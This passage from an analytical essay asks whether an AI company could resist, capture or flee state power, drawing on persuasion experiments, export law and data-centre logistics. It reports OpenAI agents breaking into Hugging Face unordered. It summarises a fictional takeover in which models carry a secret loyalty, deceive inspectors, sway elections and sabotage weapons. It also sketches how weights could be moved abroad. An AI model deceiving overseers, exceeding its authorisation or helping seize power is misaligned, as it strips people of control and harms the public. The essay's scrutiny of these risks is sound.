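Being irreplaceable didn't give Musk control over the government either. Congress passed the bill he opposed, and Trump signed it on 4 July. Tesla, Musk's car company, lost about $150 billion in value on the day of the quarrel, and within a week he said he regretted some of his posts. SpaceX also needed the government, its largest client, which paid it around $4 billion in 2025. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Congress may now look into how the military came to rely so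 heavily on SpaceX.

Ukraine had less leverage over Musk. Its army relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in 2022. That year Musk refused an emergency request to activate Starlink around Sevastopol in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. Ukraine couldn't arrest him or seize his satellites, and it had no comparable service to switch to, so it went on using Starlink. Countries that depend on American AI models would be in a similar position, though the American government could still use its police against the companies that make them.

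### Could the state keep the servers and remove the owner?

The sceptic can reply that even if a country needs a company's systems, it may not need the people in charge of them. The state could arrest the executives, appoint a manager and keep the data centres running without customers ever facing an outage. This is a better reply than pointing out that AI companies are still small.

American regulators can replace a bank's leaders and keep its services running. On Friday 10 March 2023, they closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $200 billion in assets. They appointed a new chief executive, and customers could access their money on Monday. The regulators could act so quickly because Congress had given them the power long before and they had already closed hundreds of banks. No American law provides a similar procedure for AI developers, though Congress could create one and require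 each developer to keep an up-to-date plan for running its models without its leaders.

If the government wanted Anthropic's founders gone, it would have to remove them itself, because the company's new shareholders couldn't outvote them. According to thezvi, the founders own only about 10% of the company but together control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

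If the government punished an AI company, the staff might leave. The US government can order a company to supply goods, but the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also stops it from forcing engineers to work. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the share offering made many of them rich enough to quit. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. But they thought the board had treated him unfairly, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Employees who learned that their boss had tried to overthrow the government would have much less reason to follow him, though many might walk out if they believed the charge was an excuse to punish a critic.

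Nvidia went 11 days without Huang, with its chief financial officer in charge. Its share price fell sharply, but there were no reports that it had stopped supplying chips. That supports the sceptic, since a company can run for a while without its famous founder even when investors panic. But the absence was short, and the engineers were all still there.

Keeping an existing model available takes far fewer people than training the next one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude to their own customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so their engineers presumably know much of how to keep it working. The government would still need usable copies of the weights, and executives who expected a raid might encrypt them and refuse to hand over the keys. A judge could jail them for refusing, but customers would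 have to wait for the model in the meantime.

With the AI of late 2026, the sceptic's plan would probably work for at least a few months. Without the researchers, the company's models would slowly fall behind those of rival developers, and customers could switch to those developers in an orderly way.

The plan is much weaker against a company that has replaced its engineers with AI and given its models a secret loyalty. The new manager would have to either leave the models on, which might let the conspiracy continue without its leaders, or switch them off, which would cause the outage that the plan was meant to avoid.

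### Would public ownership help?

In 2026 American politicians discussed part ownership of AI companies as a gentler way to control them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Trump said in June that he wanted to talk to AI executives about government stakes that would create "almost a partnership with the American public", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the developers, according to Fortune (2026).

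Some of the interest in government stakes came from the industry. ArcaMax reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Altman raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $43 billion at its latest valuation. Altman suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

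Trump ruled out nationalising the developers in an interview that TIME published on 1 October. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

The US government already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, bought for $8.9 billion. Its value peaked at $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

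In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, and "soft" versions such as share stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, which would weaken competition and slow innovation. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is more about prosperity and freedom than power grabs, but it matters here too because, with fewer competitors, it would take longer to find a substitute for a company the state wanted to punish.

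Owning shares in an AI company could also make the government less willing to punish it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that shares would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The direct financial effect would be modest. If the government owned 5% of Anthropic and a crackdown halved the share price, it would lose about $33 billion, less than half a percent of what it spends in a year. But a president who had promised voters a dividend from those shares might be more reluctant to punish the company than the size of the loss suggests.

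The rights that come with the shares matter more than the money. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could give officials the right to inspect its models and replace its leaders, which would make the sceptic's plan quicker and easier to defend in court. Ordinary shares without votes would give officials neither right. Full nationalisation would take control of the company from its executives, but it would give control of the models to the president, who might misuse them himself.

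## Could a company win over the government instead of fighting it?

In every scenario so far, the government wants to stop the company. If the company's allies ran the government, nobody would order the army or the police to stop it. Sam Zemurray got tax concessions in Honduras by putting a friendly president in office.

The possibility of winning over the government is the most fundamental reply to the sceptic because it accepts everything the sceptic says about the state's strength. If soldiers and police obey the government perfectly, whoever controls the government also controls them, so a company could gain the monopoly on force instead of having to defeat it. The sceptical argument covers only an open confrontation with a hostile state, not a state whose leaders are on the company's side. Of the five steps in a coercive response, the company would need to prevent only the decision to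 act.

Nearly every large company tries to win over governments, mostly by legal means. These efforts could become part of a power grab if a company's leaders used deception or broke the law to gain control that voters, courts and legislators could no longer take back.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with either a person or a frontier model, then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had paid time to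 prepare.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

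In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The threefold difference is less certain than the AI's advantage itself, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

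Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments that gives some idea of how far better technology could raise these numbers. In the experiments, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

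Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one. Training for persuasion could matter more, and it made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This suggests that a frontier developer would have trouble keeping persuasive AI to itself. But the models were far weaker than the AI Forethought worries about, so the trend may not hold.

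### Would it work on a general?

These participants were online volunteers with little at stake. If a company asked a general to help it seize power, he would be risking prison, and he could consult lawyers and colleagues before answering. He could also insist on meeting in person, where an AI's typing speed wouldn't help.

The closest evidence on people who are on their guard is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who had read it argued back more. Because most of the effect remained, suspicion alone may not protect an official who keeps talking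 to the model.

Changing an official's opinion also might not change what he does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports that AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Signing a petition is also quick and carries little career risk, so the result may not apply to an official whose decision could end his career.

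No experiment has come close to showing that AI could persuade a general to commit treason, but the company wouldn't have to ask for treason. It could ask one official to postpone an inspection and another to choose its model over a rival's, and each request might look reasonable. The model would have hundreds of chances to influence an official who used it every day. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

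### Shifting voters

A company could try to influence voters instead of officials. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) by having AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed voters' preferences more than typical video adverts do. Scientific American quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as putting the American shift at "a couple of percentage points", while PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts it at nearly four.

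Small shifts can decide close elections. To use invented figures, if 30% of voters discussed an election with one company's chatbot, and 2% of those voters switched from one candidate to the other because of it, 0.6% of all votes would move. That would change the margin by 1.2 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point.

Rival campaigns can also use AI, and if they use it equally well, their efforts may largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

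A slant that reaches millions of people is hard to hide, especially if it is blatant. In November 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, noticed that it rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated it with their prompts. The flattery was ridiculous enough to spot quickly, but a chatbot that slightly favored one candidate might get through a whole election before anyone could prove it. The public knows only about the slants that someone caught, so there may be others.

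### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies already spend money on ordinary political influence. In their federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta reported more than $26 million. Anthropic's lobbying spending was less than 0.1% of its revenue that year.

Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI regulation.

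None of this is evidence of a power grab. The donors disclosed the money and disagree with one another about what they want, and companies in other industries make similar donations. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that such donations have helped inspire a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, so they can also drive customers away.

Political spending hasn't made the government obey AI companies either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban. Anthropic employed lobbyists and made donations, but the Pentagon still designated it a supply chain risk in 2026, and Lutnick cut off its newest models in June.

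A company with much stronger AI than its rivals could lobby more effectively than everyone else combined. Forethought expects that exclusive access to such AI would help a small group plan political strategy, produce propaganda, and find legal weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards. The company could draft a bill with a loophole that no legislator's staff noticed. The staff could check the bill with another developer's model, but that would protect them only if the model were nearly as good as the company's.

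### An alliance with a head of state

An American company would gain more from winning over one president than from winning over a hundred legislators. A president commands the armed forces, can tell the attorney general not to pursue a case, and can pardon executives for federal crimes. His public support would also make soldiers expect one another to side with the company.

The president might want AI that is loyal to him personally, which only an AI company could provide. Forethought argues that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Loyal AI could replace many of them. A chief executive who wanted to escape regulation could therefore offer such AI to a president who planned to stay in office illegally.

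Even a friendly president couldn't protect the company from everyone. State prosecutors can charge its executives under state law, which a presidential pardon doesn't cover. Courts can rule against the president, Congress can remove him, and voters can elect his opponent. An alliance that stayed within these limits would be cronyism, which is bad but temporary. To make the alliance permanent, the company and the president would also have to overcome the state prosecutors, courts, Congress and voters.

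### A scenario of quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional scenario about how a chief executive could win over the government without a visible coup. It begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, an invented American company where hundreds of thousands of AI programmers already do most of the research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside.

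He has private access to a model that never refuses and whose conversations aren't logged. He pretends to investigate spies and gets a few compliant employees to give him extra permissions. Copies of the model then train a secret loyalty to him into the company's next system, Agent-4, which passes it on to Agent-5.

The president sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain, but by then the committee is taking advice from the disloyal AI. In early 2028 he uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival American projects and give their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and get permission to inspect Agent-5, which deceives their weaker tools. Agent-5 then writes speeches for most of the ambitious politicians, and better ones for allies of OpenBrain's chief executive. It also tilts social media in his favour.

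One of those allies wins the presidential election that November and makes the chief executive a special adviser. He replaces the other advisers one at a time. Agent-5 has planted hidden flaws in the army's autonomous weapons, so he could attempt a military coup, but he doesn't need one. He ends up like a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne.

Kastner wrote the scenario with AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI. Its members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems don't take over on their own first. Kastner says the scenario is one of a few that seem about equally likely to him.

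The scenario depends on AI that doesn't exist in late 2026, and on one company having a commanding lead. It also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want while nobody else can check them. AI Futures Project admits some tension between these two assumptions. An executive who couldn't inspect Agent-5's goals would have no proof that it was loyal to him and not using him for its own ends.

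### The scenario's weakest step

Training the secret loyalty at least partly resembles what researchers have done in experiments. The politics is harder to believe. The president and the committee dismiss OpenBrain's rivals as jealous, even though the rivals lose their businesses in early 2028 and have the money, lawyers and motive to tell the public why.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter doubted that anyone could shift so much power without the people losing it realising something was wrong. The commenter didn't think even TikTok, which controls what millions of people watch, could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, and thought an AI that tried would probably have to manipulate the media fairly openly and then discredit its critics. The reply was that Agent-5 is meant to be superhuman at politics.

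That reply makes the story consistent, but it depends on an AI being able to keep a president, a committee and an electorate deceived for more than a year while well-funded opponents tell them the truth. That ability is the most doubtful part of the story. In the persuasion experiments, the effects faded within months and shrank when people had reason to be suspicious. None of the experiments showed anything close to sustained deception of this kind.

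But the losers would also have to convince someone with power. In the scenario, the rivals notice but can't prove anything, and the president worries that China will overtake him if he switches off his best AI. That part is realistic, because governments often fail to act on correct warnings from people with an obvious motive to exaggerate.

The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals by accident. It recommends monitoring that no employee, including the chief executive, can disable, and an end to unmonitored models that obey any request. In Kastner's story, either measure might have stopped the plot in August 2027, before it involved politics.

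### Who holds the stronger hand?

A company that relies on friends in government can lose them. Khodorkovsky had friends in parliament and Ma had built one of China's most admired companies, but neither had any protection once his country's leaders turned against him.

Musk's alliance with Trump is the nearest American example. Musk's money bought him a great deal of access, but Trump decided whether that access had any effect. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led DOGE, but the two men had fallen out by June 2025. Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, an associate of Musk's, to run NASA, then renominated him in November 2025.

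An alliance to seize power would be even less stable, because neither side could hold the other to its promises. In late 2026 a president could use a company's help and then discard its chief executive, since other developers sell similar models and the FBI works for the president. If much stronger AI from that company ran most of the army, the chief executive might be able to discard the president. Each would want to take control before the other did.

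Japan's shoguns could rule in the emperor's name because they had warriors of their own. In 1868 opponents overthrew the last shogun, also in the emperor's name. A chief executive who governed through a president would face a similar danger if a rival won the president over, unless the machines enforcing the president's orders were secretly loyal to the company.

### Barak's warning about governments

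Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is more worried about what governments could do with AI. In a post giving his own opinions, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory), he argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to watch and control people. In East Germany, about 1% of the population served as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff. AI could do that work without leaking documents or refusing illegal orders.

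Barak thinks a government wouldn't need robots or AI with the intelligence of a Nobel laureate, because it already has the monopoly on force. His example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. If AI replaced its staff, its leaders could order investigations of their political enemies on a huge scale. Each AI agent might behave well and still have no way of knowing why someone had chosen its target, whereas a human official who reads the news might work it out.

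Human officials have refused such requests before. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the IRS, a list of Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe.

Barak says current models arguably can already, or almost can, automate much of the IRS's work. If he is right, the danger he describes could come much sooner than the one Kastner describes, which requires superhuman AI. But as of late 2026, no government is known to have replaced a tax agency with AI, and an agency's leaders would still have to get illegal investigations past the courts.

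He doesn't directly compare this danger with a company power grab, but he thinks preventing surveillance by one's own government matters more than preventing privacy violations by companies. His employer had just signed a Pentagon contract, which he defends in the same post while warning that it is too early to declare victory. His argument is still a good reason to be careful about solving the problem of powerful AI companies by giving a president control of their models.

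Barak writes that an AI bureaucracy would be loyal to whoever controls the models' training or their instructions. In a government agency, those could be different people, because officials would write the instructions and a company would train the model. If the company had secretly trained the model to be loyal to its chief executive, a president who replaced civil servants with that AI to escape their objections would give the chief executive control of the bureaucracy.

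## Could a company move its models and computers out of the state's reach?

A company that couldn't win over its own government might try to leave the country. American agents can't raid a building in Abu Dhabi unless the local government lets them. How much leaving would help depends on what the company could take with it.

### Weights and computers

A model's weights are easy to move. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte. The file is then one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one trillion is a plausible round number. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, according to Grogan.

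An executive could send the files abroad over a network instead of carrying the drive. At ten gigabits per second, one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to transfer. A security team could stretch that to 93 days by limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. This would help against a thief, but the chief executive could order the team to lift the limit.

Running one copy doesn't take much equipment either. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model, and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles.

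Serving millions of customers takes far more of these servers. A 300 MW site could power about 30,000, and a site as large as New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, could power about 100,000. At 130 kilograms each, those 100,000 servers would weigh 13,000 tonnes. The company would need a cargo ship to move them and a building with a huge power supply at the destination.

With the AI of late 2026, executives who fled with only the weights would have a good model, little income and no way to train a better one. But if AI became so much stronger that each copy could do the work of an expert researcher, even a few thousand servers abroad might let the company recover from a raid at home.

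### What else would have to move

| What the company needs | How easily it moves | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes by cable | The home state, if it acts first |
| Installed chips | Months by ship | The site's owner and customs officers |
| New chips | Suppliers can ship them anywhere | The United States, and Taiwan, where most are made |
| Buildings and electricity | They don't move | The host state |
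| Staff | Days, if they want to go | The home state at the border, the host through visas |
| Customers | They stay where they are | Each customer's own government |
| Money | Seconds, if banks agree | The states that regulate the banks |

Staffing would be a serious problem because most employees would have to choose between their employer and their country. The US government can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it limited the help that "US persons" could give to advanced chipmaking in China, even when no American product was involved (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The government could write a similar rule for engineers who followed an AI company abroad.

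Leaving would also make the company easier to punish financially. A company that reincorporated abroad would be foreign, so the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze its American assets and forbid Americans from doing business with it.

Foreign banks would have good reason to cooperate, since most international payments in dollars pass through the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. A bank in Dubai would probably close an AI company's account to avoid a similar penalty, unless its own government ordered it not to.

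### How far export rules reach

American export rules apply to chips worldwide. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over some goods made entirely abroad without American parts, because their makers used American designs, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". It clearly covers Nvidia's chips, which are designed in California and made mostly in Taiwan.

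On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its rules to computing that customers rent over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator starts renting them to such a company.

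The rule's limit is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw roughly 1 MW. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several connected sites, because the rule counts them together (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

But the department wrote the rule with China in mind and made it lenient for American companies. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the user has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports. An American developer can therefore build up compute in those countries fairly freely, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters abroad.

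The same rule abolished a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June, but its standing rules now focus much more on chips than on model weights, which can be transferred out in 13 minutes.

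Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. In early December 2026 the US still had no general law requiring exported chips to report their location. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add one, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress hadn't yet passed. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That same week, Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking software. The government had also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

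One recent case suggests that a company can build up a lot of compute abroad before officials act. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. American officials have investigated whether it broke export rules, and it denies diverting chips to China.

A tracker also can't switch a chip off. If a company in revolt already had a working data centre in a friendly country, the export rules would stop it from legally getting new chips or replacing broken ones, but not from using the chips it had.

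### The campus in Abu Dhabi

A company planning to escape would do better to build overseas first, openly and with the US government's permission. American companies are already doing this for ordinary business reasons.

The plan for the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi allows for 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. G42, an Emirati company, is building the first part, Stargate UAE, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and it should eventually reach 1 gigawatt. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the first 200 MW should start running this year and that everything beyond the first gigawatt is only planned. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 MW were almost finished in October, and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company who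 said work "never stopped" during the war with Iran.

That first part is only about a fifth the size of New Carlisle, but it could power nearly 20,000 of the eight-chip servers, which would be plenty to keep a model running after a raid in the United States.

The Emirati government would have a great deal of control over the campus, however. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand, so the government could cut the campus's electricity as easily as an American utility could disconnect a site in Texas. OpenAI's leaders would need the sheikh's consent to use the campus against the US government.

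Washington has set conditions too. In July 2026 it gave the Emirates a more favourable export status but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for approved users. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved users as Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and X.AI but not Anthropic. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The two companies can apply to keep it or become "U.S. companies".

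The short deadline gives Washington regular influence over a site it can't raid. That influence would be strongest while the campus was still growing, because a host government that wants five gigawatts of chips would have strong reason not to lose its supplier in a dispute over the first 200 MW.

### Data centres in orbit

Police can't raid a satellite, but the computers in orbit are tiny so far. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying five Nvidia chips, one of them an H100, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026). Google launched a test satellite with four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

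SpaceX has shown a design for a 150-kilowatt satellite, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). Matching New Carlisle's power would take about 6,900 of these satellites.

Moving its computers into orbit wouldn't free a company from the law either. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must supervise what their companies do in space. The United States could also refuse launch licences and seize the ground stations on its territory. As a last resort, it could shoot satellites down, as it did with one of its own in 2008, though destroying thousands would leave dangerous debris for everyone else.

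### Manus and Meta

China recently exercised power over a company that had moved abroad. Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company, renamed itself Manus and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion.

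Beijing soon began investigating whether the deal broke its rules on exports and technology transfer. On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo it. Small wrote in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026) that the decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped "Singapore-washing" would keep both Beijing and Washington out of their business.

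Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but obeyed China's order to reverse it. By mid-June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete everything they had made with Manus since the sale, "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

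Moving its headquarters didn't protect Manus, even with Meta, one of the richest American companies, as its owner. Meta had its own reasons to obey China, because advertisers based there brought it about $18 billion in 2024, around a tenth of its revenue, even though its apps are blocked in the country. A state can put pressure on a company abroad through whatever the company or its partners still want in that state's territory.

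The case is weaker evidence about a company that is prepared to fight. Manus had no large team of lawyers fighting the government and no huge data centre, and its agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude at launch. Beijing only cancelled a sale, which is much easier than bringing the company and its engineers back to China. Singapore had little reason to quarrel with Beijing over a startup with yearly revenue of around $100 million, but it might have more reason to protect a frontier developer.

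### When another state offers shelter

The best reply to the sceptic here is that the company could move its models and computers to another country. The host state might want the models for its own army and economy, and so refuse to hand over the people or the computers.

States have sheltered businessmen before. Marc Rich, an oil trader, moved to Switzerland in 1983 shortly before American prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and illegal trading with Iran. When a judge in New York demanded his company's documents, the Swiss authorities seized them to keep them in the country. Switzerland never extradited Rich, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001. But his companies had business in the United States, so they pleaded guilty in 1984 and paid about $200 million. Rich also had to be careful where he travelled. Pavel Durov might have avoided his arrest near Paris if he had taken the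 same care.

If a powerful state protects the company, such a dispute can become a conflict between governments. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors. Meanwhile, the United States had used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but the company survived, and with state support it helped build up a Chinese chip industry.

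But Huawei was already based in China. An American company that fled there would be subject to the Chinese state's monopoly on force, with no voters or longtime allies to defend it. The police could seize its model weights as soon as it arrived, and its executives would have nowhere else to go. They might be safe from the US government, but they would have little chance of ruling anyone.

A weaker host would be easier to dominate, as Honduras was for Sam Zemurray, but it would offer less protection. The Emirates rely on American weapons and military cooperation, and Iranian drones have already shown that Emirati data centres are vulnerable. Washington could threaten to withhold chips and military protection, and it could disable a data centre there by force if it accepted the diplomatic damage. A host strong enough to resist the United States could also take over the company.

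Much stronger AI might remove this dilemma. If a company could give a small country cyber weapons or air defences that no great power could overcome, it could both protect and control its host. The East India Company had a similar relationship with the rulers it installed in Bengal. But the company would first need enough compute in that country to develop the weapons, and the United States would have a strong reason to strike before they were ready.

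## Would rival developers and the government's own AI hold one company back?

The government can ask a hostile AI company's competitors for help, whether the company stays at home or moves abroad. It could use their models to find flaws in its own networks before the company exploits them, and to search the company's code and records for evidence. If the government shut the company down, customers could switch to the other developers. Those developers would have good reasons to help, because they would gain the customers and because a successful power grab would put them at a competitor's mercy.

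This argument makes the sceptic's case much stronger, because the company would have to overcome the state and all the other developers together. But it assumes that the government can get models nearly as good as the company's, and that those models will do the work the government needs.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a small test of the second assumption. Nobody had ordered them to, and Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents they were.

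Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried frontier models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models they tried as Claude Opus and Fable, which are made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

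Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the events of July support his claim.

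A government could avoid this problem by arranging in advance to use rivals' models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5. It could also keep an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer could withdraw it.

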